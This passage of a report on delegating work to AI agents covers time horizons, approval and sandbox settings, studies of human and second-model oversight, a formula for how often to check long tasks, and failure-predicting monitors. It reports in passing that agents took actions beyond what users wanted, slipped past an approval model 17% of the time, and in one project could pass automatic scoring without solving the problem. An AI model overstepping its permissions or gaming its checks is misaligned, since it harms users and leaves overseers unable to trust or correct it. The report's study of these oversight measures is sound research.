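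The report's explanation is that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. This is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

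The explanation fits Epoch's results, where agents did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. It fits OpenAI's results less well, because agents completed only a quarter of the serving-code tasks alone, even though engineers can test that code. Perhaps the usual tests miss important properties, such as speed under heavy use, or perhaps the code is unusually hard to work on. A principal can't reliably predict how well agents will do a kind of work from whether it looks technical.

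### Keeping one's own record

Extending OpenAI's October curve to the 40-hour database migration gives an agent about a 13% chance of finishing without help, while a one-week horizon suggests a 50% chance. Neither figure comes from the manager's own firm, where the code may be better or worse documented than OpenAI's and the staff have less practice at instructing agents.

The manager can do better by recording how the firm's own delegated tasks turn out. Before the agent starts each task, someone would record the kind of work and estimate how many hours it would take a person, always assuming the same kind of worker. Afterwards, they would record whether the firm used the result unchanged, used it after a person had helped, or threw it away. The first two outcomes are worth separating because an agent that usually succeeds with one correction is useful when an engineer is free to correct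 it, but is a poor choice to leave running overnight.

Such a record shows differences between kinds of work sooner than differences between task lengths. About a dozen tasks of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 79% and 25%. To distinguish 46% from 35% as reliably, the manager would need about 300 tasks in each length band, more than most teams delegate before the next model comes out. A small firm should therefore sort its tasks by kind first, then divide each kind into a few broad length bands once it has enough tasks.

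Published horizons still help in choosing between models, since a model that does better on METR's tasks will probably do better on the firm's. When a new model comes out, the old success rates no longer apply, and waiting for a dozen new tasks of every kind would delay the benefit of a better model by months. The firm could instead keep a set of finished tasks whose right answers it knows, and run the new model on them in an afternoon. That would also keep the mix of tasks the same from one model to the next, unlike in OpenAI's figures.

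Some entries will need correcting later. For example, a migration with the misread quarterly discount would count as an unaided success until the invoices went out.

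## How much latitude do AI agents get today?

An agent's latitude is how much discretion it has and how long it can work between checks. Coding agents have the most developed settings for controlling latitude. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to its agent Codex, distinguishes two kinds of control. The sandbox sets limits on the agent, such as which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before going beyond those limits.

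| Setting | How it works | What the human still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent stops before most edits, commands and network requests | Whether each action goes ahead |
| Approval by category | The agent takes some kinds of action freely and asks about the rest | Which kinds need no approval |
| Automatic approval with interruption | The agent acts without asking | When to step in |
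| Approval by a second model | Another model allows or blocks the riskier actions | Which systems to trust, what to block, and what to do after repeated blocks |
| Limits on permissions | The software keeps the agent away from certain files, networks or accounts | How far the agent can reach |
| Limits on time or budget | The agent stops at a set run time or cost | How much to allow, and whether to extend it |

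A principal can combine these. In the database case, the manager could let the agent work on a copy of the accounts without asking permission, but stop the run after eight hours. A time limit restricts how long an agent can run without making progress, but still lets it choose each action.

### Approving one action at a time

Approving each action gives people tight control only if they read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate isn't alarming by itself. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. They may think more carefully about plans, or find more in them to disagree with.

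Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring, and approving the command had no effect. They stopped the command only 13.6% of the time, and this rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

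This suggests that approving each action becomes a weaker check as a task gets longer. If the agent ran several hundred commands during the migration, the manager would be least attentive near the end, when the agent was ready to switch over live billing. However, testers who approved everything quickly would have reached their fiftieth request sooner, so the fall may partly reflect which testers got that far rather than fatigue. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for a new default setting.

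Approving by category means fewer requests, but a category can be much wider than it looks. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had done the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference.

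### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic made approval by a second model the default for most paid plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's current guide to permission modes gives it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Actions that only read files, or that edit files inside the project, go ahead without review.
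2. The second model checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
3. A fast first check errs towards blocking. A slower one re-examines whatever the first check flagged.
4. If the second model blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

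The second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user had said as permission. For example, if a manager tells an agent to "clean up the old tables", the second model might classify this as consent to delete them.

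Trębacz and colleagues give an example of how a similar system at OpenAI saves human attention. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the second model, Codex would have stopped for each of the other 720. The second model reviewed them and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

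In Anthropic's trial, the second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total to 943. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, agents had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the second model. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

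Under this arrangement, people make most of their decisions before the work starts, by listing trusted systems and forbidden actions, and they may not be good at it. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote in advance blocked fewer actions that went too far than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. This is a reason to start from carefully tested rules rather than write them from scratch.

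### The user's role as a measure of autonomy

Feng and colleagues rank agents on five levels by the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies these levels to the database case.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | How the user can step in | Database case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, with help on request | The user directs everything | An engineer does the migration and asks the agent for single queries |
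| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan or take over any part | The engineer converts the discounts while the agent converts the addresses |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice | Give feedback and request changes | The agent asks how to treat the odd records, then converts them |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Remove obstacles and approve actions chosen in advance | The agent asks only before it switches live billing over |
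| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs or switch the agent off | The agent converts everything and switches billing over |

The user gives up direct control of the work at level 3 and the chance to comment on the plan at level 4. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a research report. At level 3 the agent may ask what the user needs from the format, whereas at level 4 it picks a format and asks only for confirmation. They think the risks of level 5 may often outweigh the benefits, but see a case for it in closed test environments or where a person's involvement would make the result worse.

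They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent will operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first have it work alone. If the agent didn't reach a required score, the evaluator would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it did.

The scale is based on who makes decisions, but it doesn't specify how long an agent can work alone. Feng and colleagues mention "extended" or "long" time horizons at levels 3 and 5 but give no durations, and a level 4 agent could run for ten minutes or ten days before it needed approval. In their test, an agent might complete ten-minute tasks alone but need a collaborator on 40-hour ones, so its level would depend on which tasks the evaluator chose. A certificate would be more useful if it gave a level for each of several task lengths.

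The levels don't match current products neatly either. A user who approves every command has far more control than Feng's approver, whom the agent rarely consults. A user who lets Claude Code run without asking permission resembles an observer but can still interrupt and redirect it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried the five levels in a pilot survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Developers found the levels difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work.

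### Permission that runs out

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a design that puts time limits on permissions for agents that run repeatedly when nobody is present. The owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it may run and a fixed expiry date. The agent can't act on this delegation directly. Before each run, the system uses it to issue a separate permission that covers only that run and soon expires.

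Suppose that after the migration, the manager wants an agent to compare the two databases' invoices every night for three months. The standing delegation would last three months, and each night's permission perhaps an hour. If on Tuesday afternoon the manager forbade the agent to read customers' addresses, that night's permission would include the new rule. Anyone who stole a permission could use it only until it expired, and the manager could end the whole arrangement by cancelling the standing delegation.

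AgentBound limits how long an agent may act but not how much it does in that time. At the speed assumed for the migration, an hour's permission allows a day's work, so the permission may also need to limit how many records the agent can change. AgentBound also checks each action against the agent's permissions, the owner's rules and a description of what the action would change, and applies the strictest result. Kaul and colleagues report no test results yet.

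When a responsibility reaches its expiry date, someone must decide whether to end or renew it. In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that a continuing responsibility needs both an agreed interval and criteria for that decision. Without such criteria, the manager may renew the nightly comparison every three months as automatically as people approve commands.

### How long agents work without interruption

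In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works at a stretch. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more tightly defined work.

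Anthropic concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. It contrasts about 42 minutes for the longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns against directly comparing a model's run time with human working time. If the model works eight times as fast as a person, as assumed in the database case, it does about 5.6 hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the gap disappears for the longest turns.

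A median turn would still cover only about six minutes of human work. That doesn't prove people are too cautious, because many requests are small and METR's figure is for tasks that the agent fails half the time. Anthropic makes a better argument from the fact that the longest turns have lengthened steadily. If new capabilities alone had caused this, the length should have jumped with each new model. The smooth rise suggests that people were also learning to use existing models for more ambitious work.

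OpenAI's figures from June show much heavier use among its own staff. Johnston and colleagues added up the time that each person's Codex agents were active, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes. The median employee who used Codex on 11 June had 2.5 hours of agent work that day. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours a day, an average of three agents running around the clock, so nobody could have watched all of it. These daily totals don't show how long any one agent worked before a person checked it.

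Users tend to give an agent its largest task first, before they have seen any of its results. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be for work that would take a person over an hour.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to classify each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 as made by the user or by Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

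People who knew more about the subject also got more work from each instruction. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% in total.

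### Why experienced users approve and interrupt more

Anthropic's February study also found that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they use it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

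Anthropic's explanation is that new users supervise by approving actions beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A manager often makes the same change with a new employee, at first signing every purchase order and later just watching the spending and asking about anything odd.

The figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, since those who disliked it would have stopped using it. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some users may only have needed time to find the other settings. And a longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were twice as long as new users', interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than new users make by interrupting 5%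 of theirs.

Supervising an agent also differs from managing an employee because there can be less time to catch a mistake. An employee who orders the wrong equipment can usually cancel the order the next morning, but an agent can delete a database table in seconds, before anyone watching has understood the command. Monitoring works better for mistakes that build up gradually, such as a poor choice of approach, than for single actions that are hard to undo.

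Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026 fits that division. 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, but that may be because such commands are rarer.

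The survey gives less support to the idea that people who grant agents more autonomy compensate with other precautions. Those who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not significant. Respondents described their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. Approving a familiar action quickly can also be reasonable.

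Agents also limit their own latitude by stopping to ask questions. In Anthropic's February data, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. But according to Anthropic's current guide, approval by the second model also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The February figures may therefore overstate how often an agent on today's default setting stops to ask.

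### Do companies tie latitude to task length?

The permission modes in Anthropic's guide depend on the type of action and where it takes effect, not on how long the task would take a person. For example, an agent may be able to edit files inside the project folder without approval but need approval to edit files outside it. OpenAI's standard settings for Codex work in a similar way. OpenAI also describes network rules for its own use of Codex, which allow expected destinations, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

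These rules cover only two products, and other companies, or the safety policies of these two companies, may use task length. Anthropic cites METR's time horizons in both of its usage studies as evidence of what agents can do, not as a limit on what users should delegate. Task length may be harder to use in a rule because someone has to estimate it before the work begins, whereas software can detect what kind of action an agent has requested.

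One of Anthropic's limits, the limit of 20 blocks, affects long runs more than short ones. If the second model wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach the limit after about 5,000 actions on average. Long jobs will therefore sometimes go back to a person just because they are long.

The latitude an agent gets seems to depend more on the user than on the work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained, and the survey didn't compare tasks of different lengths. Two managers at the same firm could easily give the same agent very different latitude on the same migration, so Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions.

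Among developers who had stepped in because an agent was taking too long or costing too much, 63% wanted it to check in when it exceeded the expected time or computing use, compared with 20% of the other developers. To apply this rule to the migration, the manager would have to write down the expected five hours before the agent started.

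## How often should a long task be checked?

Daily checks may suit new staff, but not an agent that finishes the job in five hours. Computer engineers faced a similar problem with programs that ran for hours on machines that often failed. Saving a program's progress, known as checkpointing, takes time, but a crash destroys all work since the last save. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gave a formula for the best time between saves, which engineers still use. Young applied it to an IBM computer on which jobs failed about once every 14.7 hours and a save took 15 seconds. The best interval was about 21 minutes.

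The same reasoning gives a review interval for a delegated task. The result illustrates the trade-off between checking more and less often, but it has not been tested as a rule.

### Deriving the interval

Suppose each check takes the manager *c* hours. The delegate makes a serious error once every *M* hours of work on average, and losing an hour of work to an error is as bad as losing *k* hours of the manager's time. The manager checks after every τ hours of work.

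1. The checks cost c/τ per hour of work.
2. An error can fall anywhere between two checks, so on average the delegate builds on it for τ/2 hours before the manager finds it.
3. With one error every *M* hours, the lost work costs kτ/(2M) per hour of work.

The total cost per hour of work is therefore

c/τ + kτ/(2M)

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

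τ = √(2cM/k)

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives Young's formula for data centres by adding up losses in much the same way.

Take an agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours. If it fails at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life model, *M* is 8 ÷ ln 2, or 11.5 hours. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes, so *c* is 0.25, and the agent works eight times as fast as a person.

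| Cost of an hour of lost work (*k*) | Best interval in working time | Same interval in run time | Cost of checks and lost work, per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (cheap to redo) | 7.6 hours | 57 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.4 hours | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10 (costly harm) | 0.76 hours | 6 minutes | 39 minutes |

Computing time is cheap, so *k* may be well below 1 if an error only means that the agent has to redo some work. It is much higher if each hour of faulty work does damage elsewhere. In the last row, the manager would spend 15 minutes checking after every six minutes of run time, and the agent would be idle most of the time.

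Young assumed that people notice a failure as soon as it happens, so the lost work is everything since the last save. An agent's errors often go unnoticed until the next check, in which case the lost work is everything done after the error. Both losses average half an interval, so the formula stays the same, provided the manager can find where the work went wrong and keep what came before.

If the manager has to throw away all the work since the last check, the average loss doubles and the factor of 2 disappears from the formula. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact version for this case, which also allows for a second failure while the agent redoes the work. For *k* = 1, it gives 1.6 hours between checks instead of 2.4. Version control or dated copies of the work can therefore let the manager check less often.

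The approximation becomes less accurate as τ approaches *M*, because several errors may then fall in the same stretch. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), a summary of a later paper by Daly, gives the condition that the interval plus the time to save must be much shorter than *M*. In the first row of the table, the interval of 7.6 hours is two thirds of *M*. An exact calculation, in which the agent redoes everything after the first error in each stretch, gives 6.8 hours. For *k* = 1 it gives 2.3 hours, so the simple formula is close enough there.

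### Longer horizons need more checks per task

The best interval grows with the square root of the agent's horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the interval by only about 1.4 if nothing else changes. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should work for 3.4 hours between checks, compared with 2.4 hours for the agent with an eight-hour horizon. A principal who doubled the interval each time the horizon doubled would soon be checking too rarely.

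If principals use agents' longer horizons to delegate longer tasks, each task will need more checks. An eight-hour task divides into about three stretches for an agent with an eight-hour horizon, while a 32-hour task divides into almost seven for an agent with a 32-hour horizon. The checks are further apart in the longer task, but the gaps between them have grown less than the task has.

How often to check the 40-hour database migration depends on which horizon estimate the manager accepts. A horizon of one working week means a check every 5.4 hours, or about seven checks. The 2.2-hour horizon estimated from OpenAI's internal figures means a check every 1.3 hours, or about 32 checks.

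The interval doesn't need to be exact. Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the total cost by only 25%, and a manager would have to misjudge *M* by a factor of four to get the interval wrong by a factor of two. For the migration, 2.6 hours is about twice the shorter interval and half the longer one, so a manager who couldn't choose between the two horizons could check every 2.6 hours, and the total cost would be about 25% above the minimum whichever horizon was right.

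The time a check takes matters as much as *M*, and it may not be fixed. If reading time grows with the amount of work, only the fixed part of the check belongs in the formula, because the manager has to read the same total amount however it is divided. For example, if the manager spends five minutes of each 15-minute check remembering what the job was about and ten minutes reading, the best interval for *k* = 1 falls to 1.4 hours. At the extreme, where checking time is purely proportional to the amount of work, the best policy in Zhao and colleagues' model is to check after every step.

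### Tests of the formula

Zhao and colleagues tested their version on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. The model got about 5% of steps wrong, and one wrong step made the rest wrong. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. With checks, a program examined each stretch of steps and sent the model back to the last approved step if it found an error. The researchers set the cost of a check at 1, 4 or 16 times that of a model call. The cheapest intervals between checks were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as they had predicted, so the best interval doubled each time the cost of a check quadrupled.

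In a separate trial on 100 new chains, checking every four steps left only one failure and used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain, as predicted. The formula gave good intervals even though it assumes a constant error rate and the actual rate varied sharply between steps. But arithmetic is an unusually favourable case, because a program can verify each result perfectly and everyone agrees on what counts as an error.

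Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested a related model with people. In a pilot study, eight participants supervised commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel, and seven disliked having to wait until the end to confirm the result. The researchers noticed that people followed the same sequence: confirm the result, diagnose where it went wrong, correct the error, and wait while the agent redid the rest. They wrote a program that chose checkpoints to minimise the expected total time of this sequence.

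Next, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. With intermediate checks, tasks took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Participants spent more time confirming but less on diagnosis and redoing, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker because there was less to look at, which supports the idea that part of the time a check takes grows with the amount of work.

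The saving would be smaller in practice, because the comparison used only runs that contained an error. At the reliability the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have contained no errors, and the extra checks on them would have been wasted. The tasks also lasted only about four minutes. Each check takes longer when people return to a migration after several hours, because they need more time to remember what they were checking.

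Zhou and colleagues also simulated checkpoints placed at random. With the same number of checks, the best random schedules were only slightly slower than their own. When every step is about equally reliable, a principal can therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks, without calculating exactly where to put them.

### When the reviewer misses errors

The derivation so far assumes that a check finds every error. Suppose instead that each check catches an existing error with probability *q*. The error waits τ/2 on average for the first check, and then for another 1/q − 1 intervals on average until a check catches it. The average time undetected is

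τ(1/q − 1/2)

and the best interval becomes

τ = √(cM ÷ (k(1/q − 1/2)))

If the manager catches only half of the errors at each check, the best interval for *k* = 1 falls from 2.4 hours to about 1.4, and the total cost rises by 73%. It can therefore be worth spending much longer on a thorough check. The total cost of spending 45 minutes every 4.2 hours on a check that catches every error would be no higher than that of spending 15 minutes every 1.4 hours on one that catches half.

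The time a slight shortfall goes undetected is close to Jaques's early definition of time-span. It explains how his invoice clerk could have a time-span of four weeks under a manager who was there every day. If the manager had a 5% chance each day of noticing the shortfall, it would go unnoticed for 19.5 working days on average.

In 5 of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' pilot study, participants didn't identify an error. In two of these, it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Anthropic's testers, who approved single commands, missed far more.

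According to the formula, a manager who misses many errors should check more often, but more frequent checks could make the manager less attentive, as repeated requests may have done to Anthropic's testers. That would lower *q*, and the extra checks would achieve little. The formula also treats each check as an independent chance to catch the error. But a manager who has misunderstood the quarterly discount in the same way as the agent will miss the mistake every time, so a different kind of check is more useful than repeating the same one.

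Reviewers can also reject good work, and Zhao and colleagues' model accounts for this. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a reviewer passes half of the wrong ones but sends back 10% of the right ones. After one check, 2.8% of accepted steps are wrong. Requiring a second, independent approval lowers this to 1.6%, but raises the average number of attempts per accepted step from 1.14 to 1.28. If reviewers are no more likely to accept right steps than wrong ones, adding more checks doesn't improve the accepted work.

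When a check misses an error, the approved version contains it. Saxena and colleagues recommend that data centres keep more than one saved state, because the latest may already include the fault. They also calculate that if errors take longer to show up than the usual interval between saves, the best interval is slightly longer than that delay. However, *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) concludes that Young's formula remains a good approximation whatever the delay. This conclusion is more convincing, because a fixed delay adds about the same loss to every error however often the system saves. For the migration, the manager should keep a copy from every check until the first quarterly invoices have gone out, since a fault found then could date from any stage of the work.

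### When errors don't arrive at a steady rate

The best interval can differ a lot between tasks. The mixture of hard and easy tasks that fitted GPT-5's results had half-lives of 37 minutes and 20 hours. If each check takes 15 minutes and *k* = 1, the best intervals would be about 40 minutes for the hard tasks and 3.8 hours for the easy ones. A manager who used GPT-5's overall horizon would check both kinds every 77 minutes, about half as often as is best for the hard tasks and three times as often as is best for the easy ones.

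Errors can also cluster within a task. Young wrote that computer failures clustered in practice because people wrongly thought they had fixed the cause, but he treated failures as random to keep the mathematics simple. A manager can apply the same formula separately to each part of a job, and should check twice as often where errors are four times as frequent. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which four steps in the middle were 75% reliable and the others were 90% or 95%. Their program concentrated its checkpoints around the weak steps.

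Checking matters more at the start of a task, even if errors are no more common there, because more work depends on it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, intermediate checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. A manager can read a plan for the migration in a few minutes, and users of Claude Code often reject the plans they see, so a check before the work starts is probably the most useful for the time it takes.

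Handovers between sessions are another likely place for errors, because details can get lost. In the ten-day project that Nijkamp and colleagues describe, the main agent's context was reset 47 times. They don't report how many errors began at a reset, so it is uncertain whether handovers deserve extra checks. But checking at a handover takes less effort, because the agent has just written a short description of the work for its successor.

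### Checking at milestones or by the clock

Young pointed out that if programs could save only at the end of a step, and the steps varied in length, his interval was just a design goal. The same is true of most delegated work. When the customer accounts are only half converted, the billing program may not run, so the manager would learn little from looking at it. Once the conversion is complete, a test can compare the two databases.

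Moving a check to a convenient point adds little to the total cost. Checking at 1.5 times the best interval, or at two thirds of it, raises the total by about 8%. With a best interval of 2.4 hours, the manager could therefore choose any milestone between 1.6 and 3.6 hours after the last check. A natural stopping point that makes the check a little quicker or more thorough would easily make up for the increase.

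*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it matters when an agent is stopped. Its system stops coding agents that seem likely to fail, then starts a new attempt that can reuse the interrupted edits. At the more sensitive setting, stopping agents immediately ruined 18.8% of the interrupted runs that would have succeeded, compared with 8.8% when the system let them finish their current group of edits first. At a less sensitive setting that stopped fewer runs, waiting made almost no difference to the overall success rate.

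Nijkamp and colleagues checked the agent's work at milestones. Before the agent committed computing time or recorded a claim, a fresh session of the model with no history of the project reviewed the plan and the evidence. The 30 reviews produced seven critical findings. One review found that an agent could satisfy the project's automatic scoring without solving the problem. Another found that a rule for stopping an experiment would have compared it with the control during a temporary dip in the control's results. In both cases, a check at fixed intervals might have come after the agent had used the computing time or recorded the result.

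The same project also used timed checks. Three worker sessions had failed to speed up the training of a large model, which took 958 seconds per step. The main agent then listed six possible causes and reviewed a new worker's results every thirty minutes, each time telling it what to try next. The time per step fell to 180 seconds within one session. This is a single case, and the list of causes may have helped more than the timing. But timed checks make sense here because a stuck agent may never reach the next milestone. A principal can check at each milestone or after a set amount of work, whichever comes first.

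### Can agents ask for help at the right time?

An agent that always stopped before making a mistake would need no scheduled checks. If it instead recognised half of its errors at once and asked for help, unnoticed errors would happen half as often, and the best interval between checks would be about 1.4 times as long, rising from 2.4 hours to 3.4. Even if it recognised three quarters of its errors, the interval would only double, to 4.8 hours. The same arithmetic applies to automatic tests that catch some errors as soon as they happen.

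Agents seem to be poor judges of their own progress until late in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares an agent's stated confidence with the judgement of a second, newer model that monitored it as it searched the web for answers. Each one's score is the chance that it rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Halfway through, the agent scored 0.56 and the monitor 0.68. At the end, the agent scored 0.93 and the monitor 0.81.

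An agent's doubts about a finished answer are therefore worth reading, but a lack of doubts halfway through is only weak evidence that the work is going well. This experiment covered one pair of models on one kind of task. Its result fits a broader finding in Chen and colleagues' survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they have outside evidence, such as a test result.

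Asking also helps only if someone answers. Nijkamp and colleagues' agent referred 25 matters to a person who checked in once a day. It could keep working between these visits because it saved the person's earlier answers in a file of standing decisions, which it read at the start of every session. The project also had a list of decisions that only the person could make. With a written list, an agent can refer those decisions without having to recognise that it is unsure.

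### Can a monitor spot a failing run early?

A principal could have software watch the work and raise an alarm, instead of checking it at intervals. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to do this by reading the task and an agent's last eight steps. When the alarm was set to allow false alarms on about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 30.5% of one coding model's failing runs. Across four models, this setting reduced the text the agents processed by 15% to 20%. When the researchers allowed 25% false alarms, it caught 68.3% of failures.

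In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that such results can be misleading. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor based only on which task is harder scores 0.9 over all 20 runs, although it cannot predict which attempts at either task will fail.

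When the researchers compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In their simulations, stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved within a fixed budget only once scores reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Prediction improved as runs went on, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten in one large set of runs. Failures were harder to predict for more capable agents. Among 17 models, the weakest agent's failures were fairly predictable, with a score of 0.83, but scores for the two strongest were below 0.5.

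Wang and colleagues' system may do better because it raises no alarm in the first 20 steps and was trained partly on successful and failed attempts at the same task. But their results suggest that it also picks out hard tasks. The agent normally solved 67% of tasks, but at the more sensitive setting, restarting from scratch succeeded for only 20% of the failing runs the system had stopped. Restarting also failed for 27.5% of the runs stopped by mistake, which almost cancelled out the gain, so overall success rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could reuse the old edits, success reached 71.8%, but this used 44% more computing. Most of the gain therefore came from saving the partial work rather than from stopping the run.

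This evidence favours setting the review interval before work starts, based on the task's difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that scored 0.84 on unseen programming tasks before any agent had started them. Some of the *Last Step Matters* monitor's 0.68 score may also come from recognising hard questions.

An alarm may still be useful for deciding when a person should look, because a false alarm then wastes 15 minutes instead of a good piece of work. At Wang and colleagues' stricter setting, 76% of alarms were for failing runs, while 33% of all runs were failing. A manager who looked whenever the alarm went off would find a failing run more than twice as often as one who picked runs at random. But about 70% of failing runs never set off the alarm, so the manager would still need scheduled checks.

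## What besides length should decide how much latitude to give?

Scheduled checks help only if they can find mistakes that someone can still fix. Two tasks that would each take a skilled person eight hours can differ greatly in how easily mistakes can be found and fixed. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes tasks by eleven characteristics, of which duration is only one. Its framework covers people who delegate to AI agents as well as agents that delegate to each other or to people.

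Four of the characteristics bear most directly on latitude. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether the delegate did the work well. Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can undo the effects of a mistake. Criticality is how much harm poor work would do. Uncertainty is how unclear the inputs, the surroundings or the chances of success are. For each characteristic, the table gives two invented tasks that would take a skilled person equally long.

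| Characteristic | Working time | Task that allows more latitude | Task that allows less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 8 hours | Convert customers' addresses to a new format, which a program can compare record by record | Recommend which discounts to offer next year |
| Reversibility | 1 hour | Draft a letter to 5,000 customers | Tidy the mailing list and send the letter |
| Criticality | 3 hours | Fix a fault in the page that shows the canteen menu | Fix a fault in the calculation of sales tax |
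| Uncertainty | 40 hours | Move a branch's accounts from a database identical to one the firm has already moved | Move a branch's accounts from a database that nobody has documented |

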